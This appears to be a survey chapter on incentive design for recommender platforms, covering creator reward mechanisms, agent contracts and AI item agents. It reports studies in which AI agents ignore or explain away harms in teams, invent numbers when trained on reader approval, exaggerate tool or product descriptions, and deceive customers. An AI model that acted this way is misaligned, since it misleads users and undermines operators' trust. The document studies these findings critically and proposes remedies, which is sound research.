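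$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$$

so $b$ must be at least 1. The platform then keeps 0.9 × (1.56 − 1) = 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing and gets the glance.

A platform that trains all its agents can change their rewards directly, so it has little need for such payments. Contracts become useful when another team or an outside supplier trains the agent. Ivanov and colleagues also trained a principal to pay two agents in a game where each can collect coins that are worth more to the other. For the same total payment, a simpler hand-written scheme achieved significantly less joint benefit. The result depends on paying for the right outcomes. If the platform in the example paid for each minute watched, the agent would work carefully to find videos like A.

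### Incentives written in prose

All these methods assume that a reward is a number used to train an agent. Many language-model agents instead receive their goals in a prompt, where a reward is only text. The agent may misunderstand it, give it too little weight or ignore it.

An instruction such as "prefer videos that people find worthwhile, but keep watch time healthy" does not specify how much watch time to give up for more satisfaction. One model might switch from video A to video B when a unit of satisfaction is worth 20 seconds of watch time, and another only when it is worth 200. "Keep average satisfaction at 60%" is better but does not specify whether the average covers a session, a user or the whole platform. A designer can measure how an agent interprets an instruction by offering it many pairs of videos like A and B, varying their watch time and satisfaction, and recording when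 it switches. The designer needs to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Language models can misjudge incentives even when the rules are exact. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examines how the description of an auction affects the bids of language-model agents. The researchers had each agent state its plan, then compared the plan with the gap between its bid and the item's value to that agent. Many of the deviations were already present in the plan. Reading agents' plans could therefore reveal some misunderstandings before they affect a feed, though an agent with a sensible plan may still act differently.

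Contracts in plain language have their own problems. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated agreements and then had to carry them out. They left out contingencies that ordinary language could easily have covered, and broke the agreements when it suited them. Telling them not to break agreements, or reminding them that they would deal with each other again, reduced the violations but often made the agreements much less valuable. The paper concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares contracts that range from formal terms to plain language, and finds that agents do poorly when their positions are unequal. Agents in a feed usually have unequal positions, because the one that sets the final order can overrule the rest.

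Where possible, the platform should enforce a limit in code. A short program can calculate average satisfaction and reduce A's share of the slots when that average falls below 60%. Language models can still handle tasks that require judgement, such as identifying a video's topic.

### When no agent takes responsibility

Agents can also neglect a goal they share and understand. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single language-model agents with teams on twelve tasks, including building a news recommender. For this task and one other programming task, each team had a project manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model, one of five versions of Anthropic's Claude.

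The recommender had to pick 50 articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The researchers chose two goals for it: at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. No recommender could meet both, because even the 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of them were misinformation. The agents therefore had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

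With four of the five models, the teams' recommenders showed 12 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than those built by a single agent. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the gap was only 3 points. But the same model had the largest gap of the five on the other programming task, building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The share of sepsis cases its teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. Testing a model alone, or on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

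The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Some agents saw a problem and ignored it, explained it away or said someone else should deal with it.

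These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news recommender, which was not statistically significant. In the recommender teams, an agent noticed the misinformation in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for harm on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well but the recommender result poorly.

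Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various remedies. One made a programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Another had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement in safety over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. Improvement means less misinformation for the recommender and more cases caught for the sepsis program.

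| Arrangement | News recommender | Sepsis program |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +4.3 | +12.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead | +1.5 (not significant) | +26.4 |
| Safety document | +5.3 | +15.2 |
| Safety lead and document | +8.5 | +31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +12.4 | +24.1 |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. The lead made agents more likely to test the whole system and fix the problems they found. The document hardly changed this on the sepsis task, but it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Group chat helped with some models and not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

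When the task was to build a recommender, replacing the team with a single agent worked better than any remedy tested. Extra agents often add little to the quality of recommendations, so a designer should first check whether the job needs a team. The study covered only Claude models, and its agents built a recommender rather than running one, so teams that operate a live feed may behave differently.

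If the job does need a team, a designer could apply the same remedy to the feed with videos A and B. The document would state the 60% floor, which users and what period to average it over, and what to give up if the agents cannot meet every goal. The lead would measure satisfaction in the finished feed, not in each module, and would have the authority to change the final order.

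## Rewarding creators so that their competition serves users

A platform can set the rewards of its own agents, but creators decide what to make, and the platform influences them mainly through exposure and pay. Because ranking determines exposure, it also affects which videos creators find worth making next. A ranker that makes the best use of the videos available today can therefore lead to a worse catalogue later.

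Suppose 100 viewers use a feed. Sixty want videos on bicycle repair, and four groups of ten want pottery, chess, birdwatching and baking. Five creators cover one topic each, and the feed shows every viewer a video on the topic they want. The bicycle creator gets 60 viewers and the others get 10 each. If the pottery creator switches to bicycles, the two split that audience and get 30 each, and the other three creators also gain by switching. Once all five make bicycle videos, they get 12 viewers each, and none of them switches back because a smaller topic would bring only 10. The other 40 viewers then find nothing they want, even though the feed still matches viewers to the available videos as well as possible.

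Now suppose the platform pays each creator only for what viewers would lose if that creator left. If five creators cover bicycles, viewers would lose nothing if one of them left, so each of the five earns nothing. A creator who switches to pottery earns 10. Creators keep switching until every topic has one, and all 100 viewers get what they want. A pottery creator who returned to bicycles would add nothing and earn nothing. This payment is the difference reward used for cooperating agents, with the creator's absence as the default.

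The number of creators matters too. If the platform paid ten creators by exposure, six would make bicycle videos and four would take the other topics, with 10 viewers each, and every viewer would find something to watch. Crowding mainly harms audiences smaller than one creator's share of a popular topic's audience.

### Why adjusting the usual rewards does not help

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, generalise this example. Creator $i$ chooses content $s_i$ from what it is able to make and pays a production cost $c_i(s_i)$. A matching score $\sigma_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 measures how well that content suits user $x$. The platform pays a reward $M$ that depends on the creator's score and on its rivals' scores, $\sigma_{-i}$. The creator's payoff is

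$$u_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[M(\sigma_i(x);\, \sigma_{-i}(x))\right] - c_i(s_i)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over users. A user pays less attention to items further down the list, so if $\sigma_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score and $r_k$ the attention that position gets, the user's benefit is $\sum_k r_k \sigma_{(k)}$. Welfare is the average benefit minus the creators' production costs. Payments cancel out, because they only move money from the platform to creators.

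A reward is "merit-based" if it meets three conditions:

- Content that doesn't match the user at all earns nothing, while a perfect match without competition earns something.
- A better match never earns less than a worse one.
- A creator's reward never rises because a rival improved.

A payment rule is "monotone" if the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves. Paying by exposure meets both definitions, as does the formula for engagement-based pay that Yao and colleagues analyse.

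Monotonicity causes the crowding. Let $R_1$ be the total reward for a viewer who has one perfectly matching creator, and $R_5$ the total for a viewer who has five. A monotone rule makes $R_5$ at least as large as $R_1$. Five bicycle creators then earn $60R_5/5 = 12R_5$ each, which is more than the $10R_1$ that one of them would earn by switching to pottery. All five therefore stay with bicycles under any merit-based, monotone rule.

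Yao and colleagues prove the same for a larger game, in which slightly more than half the users want one thing and each of the rest wants something different. With many creators, welfare in the only equilibrium is at most $K/(K+1)$ of the best possible, where $K$ is the number of items a user pays attention to. Users lose at least half of the possible welfare if they look at one item, and at least a sixth if they look at five. (The paper usually divides the loss by the equilibrium welfare instead, which gives at least $1/K$.) The guaranteed loss shrinks as $K$ grows because someone who watches several videos still gets some value from a second or third one about bicycles.

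### Backward rewards

Yao and colleagues' remedy keeps rewards merit-based but lets the total fall. For each user, the platform ranks creators from best match to worst and pays the creator in position $i$

$$M_i = \sum_{k=i}^{n} f_k\,(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}), \qquad f_1 \ge f_2 \ge \dots \ge f_n \ge 0$$

with $\sigma_{n+1} = 0$. They call this a backward rewarding mechanism, because a creator's reward depends only on its own position and score and on the scores of those ranked below it. (In the most general version, the weights $f_k$ can also vary with the score.)

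The best choice is to set each $f_k$ equal to the attention $r_k$. Suppose a user gives full attention to the top item, half to the next and none to the third:

| Creator's position | Score | Reward | Score after the third creator improves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.60 | | 0.10 |

Each creator's reward equals what the user would lose without that creator. If the top creator left, the user's benefit would fall from 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3 to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95, a loss of 0.35. When the third creator catches up with the second, the user's benefit stays at 1.3, but total rewards fall because the creators become easier to replace. This gives creators a reason to look for users with fewer good options.

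The proof uses the fact that, as with any difference reward, a change that raises a creator's own payoff raises total welfare by the same amount, costs included. Economists call this a potential game, and here the potential is welfare. When welfare is as high as possible, no creator can gain by changing alone, so that outcome is an equilibrium. From any other outcome, welfare rises each time a single creator makes a change that benefits them.

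Creators who change topics one at a time can still stop short of the best outcome. Suppose 60 viewers want bicycles and 10 want pottery. One creator scores 1 on both topics, and the other scores 0.9 on bicycles and 0.1 on pottery. If the first makes bicycle videos and the second makes pottery videos, welfare is 60 + 1 = 61. Swapping topics would raise it to 54 + 10 = 64, but either creator would lose by switching alone. Yao and colleagues guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but not that creators will reach it. In their game of popular and niche topics, however, every equilibrium is optimal.

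In simulations with ten creators, backward rewards produced higher welfare than rewards for exposure or engagement. Most of the gain went to smaller groups of users, and the largest group stayed about as satisfied. The advantage shrank when creators were penalized for departing from their usual content, because all the rewards then had less influence on what they made.

Backward rewards also require money. If a platform rewards creators only with exposure and fills every slot, the total exposure per user is constant, so the rule is monotone. Yao and colleagues discuss an earlier scheme, the Shapley mediator, that can reward creators with exposure alone, but it sometimes has to show the user nothing.

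Creators may find the scheme unfair. Yao and colleagues keep the merit conditions partly because it would hurt a platform's reputation if highly relevant content earned nothing. Yet under their rule, five creators with perfect bicycle videos earn nothing when users look at only one item. The rule still meets those conditions formally because all five receive the same amount. A patient creator might also accept zero for a while in the hope that the others give up, since the last one left on bicycles will earn 60 and each one who leaves earns 10.

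### A three-week test with separate groups of creators

Real creators don't know how much they would earn from videos they have never made. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes only that creators try small changes and keep those that increase their reward. The paper simulates five creators and five users, including a central user whose tastes are midway between those of the other four. Giving each user a dedicated creator would be best for users and would also be an equilibrium, but the creators never reach it. Two stay with the central user, and a third makes content that falls between two users' tastes and satisfies neither. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, the creators spread out and cover all five users.

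Their method automates this correction. Each group of users has a weight $w$, which the platform regularly multiplies by $e^{-\alpha\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the group's recent satisfaction and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. After rescaling, dissatisfied groups count for more. The platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving those groups, to choose their videos more randomly, or to consider more videos for them.

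Yao and colleagues tested the last option for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. They paired a random 3% of creators with a random 3% of users for the treatment, and did the same for a control group. Users saw only videos from creators in their own group, and those creators reached only those users. In an ordinary experiment that split only the users, the same creators would serve both groups, so their responses to the treatment would affect both.

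The platform normally considered a new video for a user only if it ranked in the top 1% by predicted relevance for that user. In the treatment group, this threshold depended on the user's weight, ranging from the top 1% for the lowest weights to the top 90% for the highest. The researchers divided users into hundreds of groups by characteristics such as country, gender and activity, and updated the weights daily based on how likes per view had changed.

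| Outcome | Change from control |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of new videos | +0.76% |
| Views of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

The gains in likes, new-video views and topics were statistically significant. Likes per view rose by 0.43% in the largest user groups and by 1.36% in the smallest. Activity among creators with over 1,000 followers was down 0.2% in the first week but up 0.48% in the third, so the response might have been larger in a longer test.

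The researchers conclude that many creators made videos better suited to neglected groups. Their best evidence is that likes and new-video views rose together, since showing more new videos on this platform usually lowers satisfaction. But they do not report what creators made. Changing the threshold also changes which existing videos people see, and that alone could have raised likes. To separate the two effects, the platform could show the treatment group's new videos to fresh users under the old ranking and check whether those videos still did better. The test also provides little evidence about backward rewards, because the platform changed exposure but not payments.

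### When precise matching reduces output

Creators also choose how much to make, and *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models this choice. Each creator has a fixed topic and decides how many videos to make. A user is more likely to see a creator's work when there are more videos and when they match the user better, and the platform decides how much the match counts.

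Suppose 100 viewers have the same taste. One creator's videos match it at 0.9 and another's at 0.5. A viewer is worth 1 to the creator who gets them, and a video costs 1 to make. The table shows the equilibrium for three settings of the ranker:

| Chance of showing a better-matching video, relative to a worse one | Videos by each creator | Viewers who see the better match | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
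| Equal | 25 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 4 times as high | 16 | 80% | 0.82 |
| 9 times as high | 9 | 90% | 0.86 |

Viewers get better matches as the ranker becomes more precise, but the catalogue shrinks from 50 videos to 18. The better-matching creator already has most of the viewers and gains little from another video, while the other creator can't win many viewers however much they make. Yao and colleagues prove that when all users have the same taste, greater precision always raises satisfaction and, beyond some point, always lowers total output. Simulations with users of varied tastes showed the same trade-off.

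This result comes from theory and simulation, not from the three-week experiment, although it fits field evidence that people uploaded more when a platform hid its most popular creators. It also doesn't show that users are better off with less precision, because the paper's measure of long-term welfare is the number of videos. By that measure, 50 nearly identical pottery lessons would score higher than 18 good ones. A platform short of fresh material could still reasonably give up some precision. In the simulations, the best policy did so mainly for users with broad tastes, who lose least from an imperfect match.

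When creators can choose their topics, precise recommendations can benefit users by encouraging creators to specialise, an effect this model leaves out. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, simulated creators who choose what to make and earn more from viewers whose tastes they match. When recommendations were less random, creators specialised more and users were better off. Random recommendations weaken the incentive to serve a small group, because its members often see other content. A designer should therefore find out whether the catalogue lacks volume or variety before making recommendations more random.

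### Clickbait as a by-product of quality

A creator can also win viewers with a misleading title or a cliffhanger. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much quality and how many such tricks to put into a video. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip a video if watching it would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows each user the video with the highest engagement among those the user wouldn't skip.

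Suppose two creators compete for a viewer worth 1 to them. Engagement equals quality plus tricks, the viewer's net benefit is 1 + quality − tricks, and a unit of quality costs 1. When the platform ranks by engagement or by quality, neither creator can afford to be predictable, because the other could narrowly outdo them. In equilibrium each spends a random amount between 0 and 1. The results depend on how the platform ranks and what tricks cost:

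| Ranking | Average quality watched | Viewer's average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks cost almost nothing | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, a unit of tricks costs 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When tricks take almost no effort, both creators add as many as the viewer will tolerate. Higher quality lets them add more, so the viewer gains nothing from it. Immorlica and colleagues therefore find that quality and tricks rise together, a pattern they also observe in Twitter data. Random recommendations give creators no reason to invest in either, and in this example the viewer is better off with the plain, mediocre videos that result.

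In the example, making tricks harder lowers average quality from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put into tricks some of the effort they would have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and suggest that a platform might improve quality by being more open about its metric, which would make tricks easier. I would be careful with that advice, because user welfare depends on net benefit rather than quality. The viewer's net benefit in the example rises slightly when tricks are harder, because some videos then contain fewer of them.

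The model probably understates the harm from clickbait. Its users know before they watch whether a video is worth their time, but clickbait works because real people often don't. The findings also matter for backward rewards, because a platform that calculated matching scores from engagement would reward creators for tricks.

### Learning algorithms that react too slowly

Even a platform that measures quality perfectly may reward it too late. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) models creators who make something new in every period and a platform that must choose whom to recommend before it sees the new work. The platform uses standard algorithms that recommend creators with better past records more often. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how strongly those records count. Standard settings make it small in long runs, so that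 a few results don't change the recommendations too much.

Suppose effort $p$ reduces a creator's payoff by $p^2$, and the creator values each period 90% as much as the one before. Effort today raises the chance of a recommendation in each later period by at most $\eta p$. Since 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, those increases are worth at most $9\eta p$ today. Effort is therefore worthwhile only up to $p = 9\eta$, or 0.09 if $\eta$ is 0.01. This limit approaches zero as $\eta$ does, so keeping $\eta$ small to protect the algorithm from noise also reduces the creator's incentive to make an effort.

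Hu and colleagues instead propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any creator whose effort falls below a threshold. With five equal creators, staying in gives each a fifth of the next period's recommendations, worth 0.9/5 = 0.18 today. A creator will give up as much as that to stay, so the platform can demand effort just below $\sqrt{0.18}$, about 0.42. If it demands more, creators make no effort and accept removal.

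The threshold has to fall as the number of creators grows, because each gets a smaller share. A more elaborate algorithm sets a separate threshold for each creator, based on the users they are meant to serve, and recommends them to those users as long as they meet it. Creators then compete less for the same audience and can justify more effort.

These results assume that the platform observes everyone's effort exactly after each period. With noisy measurements, permanent removal would be harsh. If the platform mistakenly rated 1% of good videos as poor, a creator who uploaded a good one every week would have a 41% chance of removal within a year. Hu and colleagues leave open how to make punishment work when the platform sees only users' reactions to what it recommended. Until someone solves this, a temporary loss of exposure after several poor videos seems more sensible than a ban.

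### Entry fees and copies

Platforms can also discourage low effort by charging creators to enter. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) study creators who compete for a fixed pool of money. If more and more creators joined, each would expect a smaller share and spend less, and average quality would approach zero. Payment rules can also create barriers without a fee. When the platform pays by rank, competition among incumbents can leave no profit for an equally able newcomer. When it pays in proportion to quality, newcomers can enter if their first small improvements in quality cost little enough, which favours people who can produce mediocre content cheaply.

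In one example, three creators compete for two prizes of 0.5, and making a video of quality q costs q. The best of the three videos has an expected quality of 0.45. If the platform charges each creator a fee of 0.5 and adds the fees to the prizes, the prizes become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. After subtracting the fee, first prize is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. The best video's expected quality rises to 0.6.

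But average quality stays at one third because creators still compete for a total of 1. The fee has turned two prizes into one, which encourages creators to take bigger risks. This helps users who watch only the best video, but not those who watch all three. In a simulation of 30 unequal creators paid in proportion to quality, a small fee raised the quality of the best work, but a large one drove too many creators away. A fee also excludes people who can't afford it, such as the little-known creator with a first bicycle video.

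Copying can reduce a creator's backward reward to zero. If someone copies a pottery video and matches its score, viewers no longer need the original, and its creator's reward falls from 10 to zero. The copier also earns nothing, but a slightly improved copy would earn a little while the original creator still got nothing. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) study a related case where language models let creators reuse one another's work. Reuse can improve everyone's content, but it also tempts creators to wait for others to do the work. The authors show that standard contests can then be unstable, and they propose a different way of allocating rewards that guarantees a stable outcome. A platform that pays backward rewards would at least need to detect copies and ignore them when calculating what viewers would lose without the original.

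### When the platform has to guess what users want

Yao and colleagues (2023) assume the matching scores are known and leave errors in them to future work. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, Wang, Xu and Li (2025) study a platform that estimates users' tastes from noisy ratings. Such estimates usually involve regularisation, which pulls them towards zero unless there is plenty of data. Strong regularisation reduces random error (variance) but adds systematic error (bias).

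Suppose a user's true taste is 0.8 for bicycles and 0.6 for pottery, and the catalogue has nine bicycle videos and one about pottery. Strong regularisation might give estimates of 0.40 and 0.06, because the platform has far less data about pottery. With a fixed catalogue this does no harm, since the feed correctly puts a bicycle video first. But creators who can mix topics will match the estimated taste by making videos almost entirely about bicycles. The user's benefit from those videos is 0.88, compared with 1 if creators knew the true taste.

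Some regularisation is still useful with real, noisy data. Wang and colleagues prove in a simplified model that, under mild conditions, the best amount for a user who prefers popular content is smaller when creators respond than when they don't. For users with niche tastes, the best amount is small in both cases. In simulations based on film ratings and Amazon reviews, weaker regularisation was better for users in every configuration once creators responded. A team that tunes its model on a fixed set of past videos may therefore choose a setting that misdirects creators.

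### Whether a platform would pay

Backward rewards align creators fully with users only if the platform pays the full value that viewers would lose without the creator's work. Suppose a pottery video costs 7 to make and is worth 10 to its viewers. A creator paid the full 10 will make it, but one paid 55% of that, or 5.5, won't. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, derives a bounty that closes this gap for new creators whose work passes a short test with viewers. Nguyen also finds that a given amount of exposure encourages quality most when more of it is guaranteed at the start. This result is theoretical, like most work on creators' incentives.

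Yao and colleagues leave open how to maximise welfare within a limited budget. In the example with 100 viewers, the platform pays 100 under backward rewards. Paying 1 per view instead would cost 60 and serve 60 viewers. The extra 40 is worth spending if each additional viewer brings in more than 1 in revenue, but advertisers may pay little to reach small audiences, even when those viewers value a video highly.

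*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that maximises advertising income. The platform must leave viewers and creators at least as well off as they would be elsewhere, but gains nothing by doing more for them. Such a platform has a reason to pay for better videos, because people will sit through more advertisements to watch them. It also has a reason to add advertisements until viewers are close to leaving, so better videos might leave viewers hardly better off than before.

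## Limiting false claims by AI agents that promote content

Even creators whose pay depends on good work must first get people to open their videos, and people decide based on the title and description. Many creators now have language models write this text. Some researchers would go further and give every item an item agent that describes or promotes it to each user.

People exaggerate too, but a language model can write a different title for every viewer at almost no cost, and its developer can train it on how people respond. Suppose an item agent tries two titles for the bicycle video, "Fix a slipping chain" and "Fix a slipping chain in two minutes", when the repair really takes ten. If more people click the second, training on clicks, which don't measure how long the repair takes, makes the model more likely to write titles like it.

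Meta has trained a model this way for advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text. It trained one model to predict which version drew more clicks, then trained another to write text that the first scored highly. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with a model that imitated curated ads, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The paper does not report whether the text was accurate. Advertisers choose which suggestions to run, so they can reject a false one, but they also benefit from the clicks it draws.

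Ordinary users have a similar incentive. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing and compared posts by the same author. Posts that scored 0.1 higher received 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because they were longer and contained fewer links. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since people may use it for the posts they care about most. The researchers also didn't check whether the posts were true, though a post without links gives readers less to check it against.

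### What happened when models trained on simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on audience response makes models less truthful. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news articles.

In the social media task, the model was instructed to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". It wrote two posts about each article, and 20 simulated readers chose which one they would like. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all the readers, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce the posts that most readers chose. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each reader thought of the two posts.

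The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, flagged a post as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the article. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city:

| Model | Win rate, first audience | Posts flagged, first audience | Posts flagged, second audience |
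|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 2.70% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 5.86% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 4.39% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 5.66% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the third row. Qwen's win rate rose 7.5 points above an even 50%, and the share of its posts that were flagged rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (17 to 49 posts). Llama also won more often after training, but fewer of its posts were flagged. Even after the increase, Qwen had fewer flagged posts than Llama.

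The untrained models' rates differ between the last two columns, even though these models had not learned from either audience. This difference is probably chance variation in what the models wrote. The paper's margins of error don't cover that variation, because they come from grading the same posts three times. Qwen's increase under text feedback is larger than this variation and appears with both audiences, while its increase under rejection fine-tuning appears with only one.

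The sales result is weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024.

None of the simulated readers saw the article, so they could not penalise an invented number. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might, because they can draw on outside knowledge. Simulated readers may also be poor substitutes for particular people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that synthetic survey answers closely matched what a person's profile would predict, but only weakly matched that person's own answers. In El and Zou's one test with people, shoppers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to people, but the test does not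 show whether false claims caused it.

The grading also misses false claims that contain no numbers and flags true numbers that come from another source. A human check covered only 20 of the social media posts, and GPT-4o got 18 right. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that training on the approval of readers who can't check facts can make a model invent more numbers, even when its prompt asks for accuracy. It doesn't measure how often this happens in a real feed.

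### Tests in other settings

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about political issues in experiments with 76,977 real people. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models held conversations rather than writing posts for a feed, but the result suggests that the conflict between persuasion and accuracy is not an artefact of simulated readers.

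*KARMA* (2026) trained six models on a signal derived from Reddit votes. In the variant meant to be benign, all six became less truthful on a standard test, while in a "toxic" variant three became less truthful and three became more truthful. The votes may not have caused the declines. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that truthfulness fell about equally after training on Reddit posts and on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so training on social media text may be enough to lower truthfulness. El and Zou's models learned from their own posts, which avoids this problem, but training on a randomly chosen post from each pair would have been a better control.

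Models can also start to exaggerate without any training. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets with real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram. Each of ten tools had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. Buyer agents chose a tool for each of 360 questions using only the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

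Sellers built on all five models tested came to claim that their tools provided data the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild, and buyers' success rate never fell by more than seven percentage points. It often rose, because the new descriptions listed more of what the tools could do. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly picked whichever came first. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

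The large difference between models fits El and Zou's mixed results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a similar spread among 18 models that had an incentive to deny customers something they knew the customers were owed. A platform that lets creators bring their own item agents therefore can't assume that test results for one model apply to others.

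### TriRec: items write, the platform ranks

*Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes TriRec, a recommender that gives every item an agent but limits what the agent controls.

In the first stage, each item agent writes a short pitch for the user, based on the item's catalogue entry, a summary of the user's tastes and a memory of the agent's earlier pitches. The agent for a CD player might stress sound quality to a musician and ease of use to an older customer. Another language model then reads the pitches and scores each item from 0 to 10 for that user. TriRec calls this model a user agent, but it works inside the platform and takes no instructions from the user.

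In the second stage, the platform fills the list one position at a time, using a utility for each party:

- User utility is the relevance score from the first stage.
- Item utility is $v(k) \times \text{CTR}$, where $v(k) = 1/\log_2(k+1)$ is the attention that position $k$ gets and CTR is a predicted chance of a click, calculated from how similar the item is to the user's interests.
- Platform utility is how far showing the item would bring the distribution of exposure closer to its past distribution.

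After rescaling the utilities so that they are comparable, the platform picks the item with the highest

$$\left(\alpha_k U_{\text{user}} + (1-\alpha_k)\, U_{\text{platform}}\right) \times U_{\text{item}}^{10}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is 1 at the top position, so platform utility affects the score only at lower positions. Item utility is raised to the tenth power, so small differences in it change the score a lot. At the top position, an item with a user utility of 1 and an item utility of 0.9 scores 0.35, and ranks below an item with a user utility of 0.4 and an item utility of 1, which scores 0.4.

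Unlike agents in an auction, item agents can't bid for exposure. Gong and colleagues argue that bidding would encourage them to inflate their claims and would make the resulting allocation impossible to audit. If the platform controls exposure, its operator can set and inspect the rule for allocating it.

Offline tests of the system used records of what people had bought or rated. One test used Amazon data on CDs and vinyl, with 50 candidates per user, and measured the share of top-ten exposure, weighted by position, that went to items with no exposure in the training data. That share was 5.68% when the scoring model used raw item data, 7.62% when it used a generic pitch and 8.16% when it used a personalised one. The personalised pitch therefore raised the share by 43.6%, or about 2.5 percentage points, over raw data, and the generic pitch alone produced more than three quarters of that increase.

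Personalised pitches raised the average score of all candidates from 4.47 to 5.37, but the lead of the item the user actually chose shrank from 1.07 points to 0.80. Every item looked more suitable, so the scores were less useful for telling good matches from bad ones. The same problem was more severe in the tool markets.

The prompt already told item agents to avoid exaggeration, but many did it anyway. Gong and colleagues then restricted the pitches to facts that someone could verify in the catalogue, and had a language model audit 200 pitches per dataset. The last two rows show how much of the improvement for previously unseen items remained:

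| | CDs and vinyl | Films and TV |
|---|---|---|
| Strong exaggeration, unrestricted pitches | 8.5% | 17.0% |
| Strong exaggeration, catalogue facts only | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy gain kept | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Exposure gain kept | 86.9% | 88.2% |

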